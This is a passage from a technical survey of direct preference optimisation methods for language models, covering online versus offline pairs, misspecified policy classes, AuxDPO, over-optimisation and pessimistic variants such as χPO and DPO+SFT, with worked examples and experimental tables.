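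WPO's weight doesn't depend on which response won, so π* minimises its loss under the same conditions as DPO's. Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, and averaged five runs. WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ackermann and colleagues used pairs from the SFT model itself and found no consistent gain. WPO beat DPO in three of six comparisons, most of them single runs. That fits WPO's rationale, since pairs from the SFT model start out much closer to the policy.

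Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting by only one response in each pair. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the preferred one did worse than DPO in most settings. They conclude that it is the rejected responses that should resemble the current policy's output. But a one-sided weight depends on which response was preferred, so it changes the target. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two responses, weighting by the preferred response adds log(w₁/w₂) to the best margin, which favours whichever response is already more likely under the policy. Weighting by the rejected response subtracts the same amount. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of resembling the policy's output from the effect of this bias.

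### Experiments that isolate new pairs

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied how often they copied the trained weights into the model that generates responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

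| Generating model updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Every step (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

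The first two columns give accuracy on maths problems. The others give scores on general instructions, judged by GPT-4 for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. Generating new responses during training improved results on every benchmark and brought DPO to about the same level as GRPO. In maths, generating them with a copy of the policy updated every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, but on user requests that interval made training unstable.

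The maths results are more reliable, because the policy could not exploit a reward model's mistakes. On user requests, the reward model tended to favour longer responses, and responses grew longer during training, although Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. Those runs also used only 1,000 prompts, which they passed through about 47 times in 1,500 steps. Online DPO had new responses on each pass while offline DPO reused the same ones, so online DPO's advantage could come partly from having more distinct pairs, and not only from pairs that match the current policy.

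Shi, Zhou and Du come closer to separating the two. They trained for three rounds, generated responses in each round, and changed only the policies that supplied them. A reward model provided the labels and judged the results. The table gives average win rates against the reference model on held-out prompts, over three runs:

| Source of each round's pairs | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
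|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Current policy, with shifted pairs | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Switching to the current policy added about 5 points on both sets of prompts. The shifted pairs added 2.4 points on one set and 0.9 on the other, but the 0.9-point gain is within the variation between runs.

The current policy is a poor source of training pairs when its responses are weak. In WPO's experiments, the stored UltraFeedback pairs worked slightly better than the policy's own samples for Mistral-7B, but the policy's samples worked better for the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For both models, it worked best to combine the policy's samples with responses from GPT-4 Turbo, which can demonstrate behaviour the policy would rarely produce.

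### Costs

Online DPO needs a new label for every new pair, whereas offline DPO can reuse its labels for many passes. People are too slow and expensive to label at every step, so all the language-model experiments above used automated labellers for their new pairs. A better sampler can reduce the number of labels needed. PILAF requires about 1.5 times as much generation per pair as ordinary sampling, but in the iterative experiment it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels.

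Generating responses also requires hardware, and Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs for it in addition to the 32 used for training. Updating the generating model less often lets the generation GPUs produce many responses in parallel, so the 100-step result in maths is useful in practice.

The largest drawback of online DPO may be its dependence on the labeller, because training keeps moving the model towards whatever the labeller prefers. Sun and colleagues found with RPO that a learnt reward model's scores can keep rising while true quality falls. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training only on user requests cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both user requests and maths problems, each with its own source of labels, raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains on general instructions.

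Even error-free labels can lead the policy away from π* if they are unanimous, as they are when a program checks maths answers. Training on new pairs then keeps widening the margin as long as the policy still makes some errors. In the maths runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, fell sharply under both online DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding entropy but could not reliably keep it stable.

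## When the policy class cannot express the optimal policy

If no setting of the network's weights produces π*, some error will remain however many labels developers collect. New pairs and better samplers correct only the errors that come from the data.

### Why a network may not contain π*

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO for a policy that can be any probability distribution. DPO recovers π* only if the policy class, the set of policies that the network can represent, contains π*.

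Unlike a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, a language model cannot represent every distribution. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the number of possible responses to a single prompt. The implicit rewards it can express form a surface of at most 8 billion dimensions in a space with one dimension for every response, so almost all rewards lie off the surface. Freezing some layers or training only small adapters shrinks the surface further. Counting dimensions does not show how far the true reward is from the surface, and the distance could be small enough to ignore.

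Shi, Song and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect a problem. A language model writes one token at a time, so it must represent π* through the probability of each next token:

π*(next token) is proportional to π_ref(next token) exp(q*/β)

For the last token of a response, q* is the reward. For any earlier token, q* is β times the log of the average of exp(q*/β) over next tokens sampled from the reference policy.

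Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 2 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. After the first token "a", the reference policy gets the second one right 10% of the time, and after "b", 50% of the time. At β = 1, q* is log(0.9 + 0.1e²) ≈ 0.49 for "a" and log(0.5 + 0.5e²) ≈ 1.43 for "b", so the ratio of the probability of "b" to that of "a" is about 2.6 times as large under π* as under the reference policy. A reward model only has to check the second token, but the policy's weights must also encode how often the reference policy succeeds after each first token. Shi, Song and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

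### DPO as a weighted projection

Proposition 1 in Gopalan and colleagues extends their result for a single pair to the whole dataset. With unlimited labels, DPO chooses the implicit reward r, from those the policy class can express, that minimises

sum over pairs of n(y₁,y₂) × KL(true preference probability ‖ preference probability under r)

where n(y₁,y₂) is the number of times the pair appears. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of expressible rewards, and the frequencies of the pairs determine the direction of the projection.

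If the true reward is on the surface of rewards that the policy class can express, and the pairs connect all the responses, then how often each pair appears does not matter. If the true reward is off the surface, DPO prioritises fitting the most frequent pairs, which may give little information about which response is best.

### How DPO can lower the reward

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight, θ:

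π_θ is proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Raising θ favours response 1 over response 2, and lowering it does the reverse. The implicit reward of response 3 is always halfway between the other two, so the class cannot express that response 3 is the worst. At β = 1, π* is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), which no value of θ produces.

The implicit reward differences at β = 1 are θ between responses 1 and 3, 2θ between 1 and 2, and −θ between 2 and 3. The true differences are 1, −1 and 2. Matching them one at a time requires θ = 1, θ = −0.5 and θ = −2, so the result depends on which pairs labellers see:

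| Pairs in the data | θ | Policy | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 1 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.5 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −2 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| All three equally | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.42 | 1.15 |

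In the second row, every label is consistent with the true reward and training fits the labels perfectly, yet the average reward falls. People prefer response 1 to response 3, so DPO raises θ, and the shared weight lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. This is worse than both responses in a pair losing probability, because here the best response loses probability to a worse one.

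The failure can occur even when the data include the other pairs. DPO lowers the average reward whenever the number of pairs of 1 and 3 exceeds twice the number of pairs of 1 and 2 plus 1.65 times the number of pairs of 2 and 3. If the last two kinds of pair are equally common, this happens when pairs of 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. With a tabular policy, DPO would recover π* from any such mixture, given enough labels.

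RLHF cannot fail in this way if its reward model is correct and it finds the best policy in the class. The starting policy's KL penalty is zero, so its objective equals its average reward. The best policy's objective is at least as high, and its average reward is at least as high as its objective because the KL penalty is never negative.

Gopalan and colleagues present the example as evidence that coverage is not enough, since the uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. They are right, but the example also depends on the pairs coming from a source other than that policy. Independent draws from the uniform policy would produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would raise the reward to 1.17. Real preference datasets often contain responses from other models, and in a talk on the same work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*,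 Gopalan (2025) warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds one trainable number, δ(x,y), to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These auxiliary variables fit the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that this part no longer distorts the policy's weights.

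The method has to prevent the auxiliary variables from fitting the part that the policy should learn. Gopalan and colleagues find the boundary by studying RLHF when β is large. The best policy then stays close to the reference policy, and a quadratic function of the weights approximates the objective well. The reward affects the solution only through the quantity

average of r(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π_ref

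Adding δ to the reward leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if this average is zero when δ takes the place of r. The values of δ that satisfy this condition make up what mathematicians call a null space. In the large-β approximation, the true reward always equals the implicit reward of the RLHF solution plus some δ from the null space (and possibly a constant for each prompt). AuxDPO therefore searches for both at once, by minimising the average of

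−log σ( r̂_θ(x,y_w) + δ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l) − δ(x,y_l) )

plus a penalty, λ times the squared length of the average of δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the responses in the dataset. The penalty keeps δ near the null space. Without it, the auxiliary variables could fit the labels on their own while the policy stayed where it was. After training, developers discard them and keep the policy.

In the three-response example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2. Setting θ = −0.5 gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives exactly 1, 2 and 0, the true rewards. Every pair now fits, so the frequencies no longer matter. With 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of 2 and 3, and 50 of 1 and 3, Gopalan and colleagues report these results:

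| Method | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.10 | 0.969 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 |

IPO loses less reward than DPO only because it changes the policy less. With 10 comparisons of each pair, IPO raises the reward to 1.03, DPO to 1.17, and AuxDPO again to 1.20.

AuxDPO still needs every relevant comparison. If the data contain only pairs of responses 1 and 3, any θ fits perfectly, because δ can make up the difference.

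AuxDPO's accuracy also depends on the assumption that β is large. At β = 10, the best θ for the RLHF objective is −0.053 and AuxDPO gives −0.050. At β = 1, the best θ is about −1, but AuxDPO gives −0.5. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as β grows, but DPO's default β is 0.1, and the proof does not cover values that small.

The version for language models also differs from this theory in the size of the null space. In the theory, the null space is large because possible responses far outnumber the weights. In full fine-tuning, however, Gopalan and colleagues compute the penalty on small batches, which contain far fewer responses than the model has weights. The gradients of a few different responses will almost always be linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly. To avoid this trivial solution, they add a small term that rewards larger values of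 δ. The auxiliary variables in the trained models therefore satisfy the condition only approximately, and some of their effect may be unrelated to the null space.

### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro. RewardBench 2 contains prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro contains about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each, so they created preference pairs by pairing the correct answer with an incorrect one. They either trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest, or trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmark.

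Their main comparison uses a ranking metric, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change from the untrained model for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training data | Test data | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| UltraFeedback | MMLU-Pro | 6.3 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
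| RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 18.8 | 43.3 |

Across the three models, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, by 6 to 29 points. The largest gains came on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. However, ranking accuracy on stored responses is a weak indicator of the policy's quality.

A second test is more informative, because the model had to generate its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives the percentage that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly:

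| Training data | Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's score in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). Training with AuxDPO raised the score in all ten.

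The two metrics can rank methods differently. With the same starting model and UltraFeedback as training data, DPO-Positive improved ranking accuracy on MMLU-Pro less than DPO (6.1% against 8.2%), but the model it trained generated more correct answers. Neither metric measures the KL divergence or the distance from π*, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge more than preferences.

If misspecification explains AuxDPO's advantage over DPO, the advantage should be largest when developers restrict the policy most. Gopalan and colleagues found some support for this, since AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or small adapters within it. But AuxDPO also did much better when they trained every weight, which restricts the policy least, so other effects of the auxiliary variables may contribute. AuxDPO also uses more memory. Training the 8-billion-parameter model reserved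 about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### When RLHF or DPO does better

RLHF fits a reward model and a policy, and either model class can be too limited to express the optimal one. Shi, Song and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO in four cases, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and score each method on the true objective.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
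|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π*** | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy class does not contain π*** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may fall short | Either method can do better |

To show that DPO can fall short when only the policy is limited, they use a policy class with the same form as the one in Gopalan and colleagues' example, with θ between −2 and 2. The true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, and β = 1. The best policies in this class make response 3 unlikely by favouring either response 1 or response 2. RLHF does this at θ = 2, where the policy is (0.87, 0.02, 0.12) and the objective is 9.9. DPO stays at the uniform policy (θ = 0), where the objective is 8, because labels that prefer response 1 to response 3 push θ up, labels that prefer response 2 to response 3 push it down equally, and labels comparing responses 1 and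 2 are evenly split. Drawing new pairs with PILAF does not help, because its updates also push θ back to zero from either side.

In the opposite case, the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, so the reward model must score response 3 halfway between responses 1 and 2. The reward model's best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO recovers π* because its policy is unrestricted.

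When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO choose the same estimated reward and end at the same policy. Online DPO can then do better than both. Shi, Song and colleagues give an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same policy class. Offline DPO on equally common pairs settles at θ ≈ 0.76, with an average reward of 15.8. Comparisons of responses 2 and 3 keep θ low, because fitting them requires a negative θ. As online DPO shifts probability to response 1, it draws fewer of those comparisons, and θ rises to its limit of 2, where the average reward is 21.0. RLHF in this comparison uses a reward model fitted once, on pairs from the reference policy, so the result is evidence for using new pairs rather than for DPO itself. Refreshing the reward model's data might help RLHF in the same way.

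If the policy and reward models are both limited but in different ways, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on the case. In one example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, but the only available reward model ranks response 1 first and wrongly places response 3 above response 2. RLHF still scores 0.729 on the objective, against 0.667 for DPO, because optimising the wrong reward happens to make response 3 less likely. Such examples show that a result is possible but don't show how often it occurs.

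In all four cases, the DPO policy is the best policy in its class for its own implicit reward, and the RLHF policy is the best in its class for the reward model. Which method does better therefore depends on which estimated reward is more useful for choosing a policy.

### Sample size when the reward is simple

Even if the reward model can express the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO may need more preference labels than RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues prove this for two-token responses where the reward for the first token is a weighted sum of d features and only k of the weights are nonzero. Such sparsity is plausible if people judge responses by a few qualities.

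A reward model can look for a sparse solution. DPO cannot, because the policy's weights for the first token must also represent the expected value of what follows, as in the earlier example with "a" and "b". That adds a second set of weights, which in general are all nonzero. Measured by the average squared error in reward differences over n labelled pairs, the results are:

- Reward learning that allows at most k nonzero weights has an error of order k log d / n.
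- DPO has an error of order d/n, and no other way of estimating the policy's weights can improve on this order.

With d = 1,000 and k = 50, k log d is about 345, so DPO's error is about three times as large, ignoring constants. Here the reward depends on 5% of the features, which is realistic: Shi, Song and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At d = 1,000, that range makes DPO's error roughly 2 to 3.5 times as large. The gap would be much wider if the reward depended on only a few features.

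Finding the best k features exactly quickly becomes infeasible. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO requires at least about d² labels, or a million in this example. At that point the practical method's guarantee is about 0.019 and DPO's is 0.001, again ignoring constants. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not prove that it beats DPO. The proof also fixes the second token's weights at their true values, uses a specially designed set of features, and does not directly extend to responses of three or more tokens.

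### Experiments with restricted models

Shi, Song and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful responses. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They compared online DPO with a version of RLHF that replaced PPO with the squared-distance form of reward distillation, training the policy to match differences in the reward model's scores on newly sampled pairs. They repeated each experiment three times.

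The results matched the theory. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but let the reward model update only its last block and output layer, and also when they restricted both models. When they restricted neither, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they scaled up the rewards, which fits their finding that online DPO follows the true objective less closely when reward differences are large.

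The experiment with a weak reward model does not isolate the effect of capacity, because online DPO had better information as well as a less restricted model. DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward on every new pair, while the restricted reward model learned from a fixed set of labels in the dataset.

An experiment on sample size compared DPO with a reward model, both trained from the same SFT model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for either general quality or safety. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the view that reward models learn more from limited data, but it does not test the k log d / n rate, because the experiment did not use a method that looks for sparse solutions.

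Shi, Song and colleagues also cite the 2023 film-review experiment, in which DPO outperformed PPO, and attribute the result to a weak reward model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also outperformed the version of PPO that used the true sentiment classifier.

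## Responses the data do not cover: over-optimisation and pessimistic variants

Even when the policy class contains π*, DPO can assign the wrong implicit rewards to responses outside the dataset, because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. If training moves probability towards unseen responses whose implicit rewards are too high, the model can get worse while its loss improves. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The usual defence is pessimism, which means treating a response as poor until there is evidence in the data that it is good.

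### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose a policy μ produced the responses in the dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover another policy π with a coverage coefficient:

Cov(π) = average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses drawn from π

The coefficient Cov(π) is 1 when π equals μ, and it grows as π favours responses that μ rarely produced. If the estimated reward has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from μ, its average error on responses from π is at most ε√Cov(π).

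Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for one good policy, such as π*, while all-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy in the class. In the three-response example, if μ is the reference policy, the coefficient is 1.75 for π* at β = 1 and 5, the highest possible value, for the policy that always answers C. The gap is far wider for a language model. If μ gives some string a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the policy that always produces that string has a coefficient of 10¹⁰⁰, even though no good policy would produce it.

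Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline DPO needs a strict form of all-policy coverage, which caps the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) at some constant M for every policy and every response. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy and that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate to within ε on average for responses drawn from that policy. With the cap, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order Mε. Without it, the objective can be minus infinity.

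The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two by the same small amount, so the margin between them is exactly right. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the first two lose goes to the third. At β = 0.1, an underestimate of 0.1 gives the third response a probability of 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. A real reference model gives every string some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though it could be very large. The proof shows that such a policy fits the data, but not that training would find it.

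RLHF needs less coverage from the data than DPO does. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy for those scores has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. This result depends on the scores being bounded and on RLHF measuring the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. RLHF needs no new preference labels for those responses, whereas online DPO does, and the theorem does not cover online DPO. The guarantee can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a policy within it can put half its probability on a response that is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely as it was under the reference.

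### Why the KL penalty does not restrain DPO

Measuring the KL divergence requires samples from the policy, and offline DPO draws none. An unseen response can therefore gain any amount of probability without adding to the loss.

The derivation of DPO does not prevent a policy from putting most of its probability on a response absent from the data. Huang and colleagues prove that every policy maximises the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward. If a DPO policy favours an unseen response this heavily, the implicit reward of that response is high enough to justify the KL penalty, but the data provide no evidence of whether its true reward is that high.

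Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing measurement. During training it samples unlabelled responses from the current policy, estimates the KL divergence from them, and adds λ times the result to the DPO loss. They tested it on TL;DR with two Pythia models, averaging three runs:

| Model | DPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO win rate | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
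| Pythia-1.4B | 42.2% | 44.9 | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.4% | 69.0 | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved both measures, but its win rates were still below those reported for PPO in a similar set-up. Its extra penalty also moves the minimum of the loss from π* towards the reference policy.

Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. Song and colleagues describe a policy class whose shared weights keep the implicit rewards of three responses evenly spaced. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and labellers compare only the second and third responses. DPO fits a reward gap of 1 between those two, and the even spacing puts the first response another 1 above the second. The resulting policy is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), which is π*, although both labelled responses have lost probability. If the first response were the worst, the labels would be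 the same and DPO would reach the same policy.

### Evidence of over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in RLHF. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against the proxy.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and hinge-norm (which they call SLiC) at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a small β, the best checkpoint often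 came after only a quarter of an epoch.

The 1B model reached the highest KL divergences and began to decline almost at once. Larger models declined less. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than those trained with the other two losses, and the 6.9B IPO model showed little or no decline.

They fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF, with win rate in place of the gold score:

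R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support this formula.

The fall must come from estimation error or from a judge who disagrees with the labellers, because the average true reward of π* rises as β decreases and π* moves further from the reference policy. These experiments do not show how much of the estimation error comes from poor coverage. TL;DR pairs seldom have enough labels to limit DPO's margins, and IPO's better results suggest that near-certain labels are part of the cause.

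Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues isolated the unseen responses in a smaller experiment. They trained a small recurrent network, which chooses one of three actions at each step, on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and hinge-norm all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Length explains only part of the decline in summarisation, because DPO with a length penalty also over-optimised, perhaps more severely. Developers also could not use the training statistics to find the best checkpoint, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward accuracy tracked the win rate for models of a given size.

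Later experiments found similar results. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with DPO on TL;DR at β = 0.05, and its win rate fell from 55.8% after one epoch to 38.0% after four. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The decline began later than in the Pythia experiments, possibly because the training updated only small adapters. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was again worse than the one with the highest win rate.

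### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy within the data, and add a stronger one. The chi-squared divergence is

D(π‖π_ref) = ½ × average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² over responses drawn from π_ref

When the pairs come from the reference policy, Cov(π) = 1 + 2D(π‖π_ref), so the penalty grows with Cov(π), which bounds the reward error on the policy's responses.

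Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), starts from the average reward minus β times the sum of the two divergences. The best policy for this objective satisfies

r(x,y) = β φ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a function of the prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z

The new divergence contributes z and the KL divergence contributes log z. The KL part is still necessary, because the chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula then fails. As in DPO, the function of the prompt cancels when two rewards are subtracted. The loss is the average of

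−log σ( clip[ β φ(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β φ(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Clipping limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R, where R is now the largest possible reward. It also stops unanimous labels from widening the difference without limit.

To see the effect of the new link, suppose one rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. At β = 0.1, with the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy multiplies the rare response's probability by about 22,000. With both penalties, the factor is about 9.

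χPO has a different target from π*. In the three-response example at β = 1, π* is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), while χPO's target is (0.33, 0.33, 0.34). Lowering χPO's β to 0.42 changes its target to (0.13, 0.34, 0.53), which is much closer to π* at β = 1.

χPO is guaranteed to earn nearly as much average reward as any policy the data cover well. With n pairs and the right β, its shortfall against a policy π is at most of order √(Cov(π)/n). Developers cannot know the right β in advance, and without it the bound is of order Cov(π)/√n. The bound also contains a factor of e²ᴿ, which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, pairs drawn from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains χPO's target. If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rely on single-policy coverage alone.

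An example with four responses and ten training pairs illustrates χPO's advantage over DPO. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, and the true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The model class allows only one other reward function, which swaps the rewards of the second and third responses. There is a 12% chance that neither of these responses appears in the data, in which case both reward functions fit equally well. If training picks the wrong one at β = 0.1, DPO gives the worthless third response a probability of 0.94, and average reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO gives that response a probability of 0.26, and average reward rises to 0.36. Tuning β for each method closes most of the gap, with average rewards of about 0.37 for χPO and 0.34 for DPO. χPO's theoretical advantage appears as the dataset grows, because DPO then approaches the reward of the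 safe first response far more slowly.

The TL;DR experiment gives a similar picture. These are win rates for Pythia-1B, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At their best settings, the methods perform equally well, within the variation between runs. χPO's advantage is that it is more robust to long training and a badly chosen β. Part of this robustness comes simply from stronger regularisation, since at the same β its policies stay much closer to the reference policy.

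### The supervised term as a penalty

Several methods add to DPO a supervised loss on preferred responses, usually to stop the probabilities of those responses from falling. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that the same term follows from pessimism about the reward. They call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Later papers use the name DPO+SFT, which avoids confusion with NVIDIA's RPO.

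They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to look bad but pays a price for contradicting the labels. The developer picks the policy π with the best worst case, maximising the minimum over rewards r of

η × [average of r under π − average of r under π_base − β KL(π‖π_ref)] + (logistic loss of r on the labels)

The baseline policy π_base is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The weight η sets how far the adversary will go against the labels. The objective reduces to a simple loss in four steps:

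1. Reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses the reward first and the developer responds with the best policy. Under conditions on the reward class, this leaves the solution unchanged.
2. Replace the developer's response with the known formula for the optimal policy. The bracket becomes β log Z(x) minus the average of r under π_base.
3. Write r in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel.
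4. Drop the terms that do not depend on the policy in training.

What remains is

DPO loss − ηβ × (average of log π_θ(y|x) over responses drawn from π_base)

If π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the second term is the ordinary supervised loss on them.

When labellers in the three-response example compare only B and C, DPO leaves the probability of A undetermined. Adding a small supervised term moves all of A's probability to B and C, which gives about (0, 0.36, 0.64). This pessimistic choice is good if A is the worst response, but if A is the best, it removes the response the policy should favour.

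The supervised term does not make DPO less certain about the responses it has seen. In an example from Liu, Lu and colleagues, the only label prefers a to b, and c is unseen. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so probabilities of (0.5, 0, 0.5) for a, b and c are a solution. DPO+SFT gives (1, 0, 0). With the example's rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, π* at β = 1 would be (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

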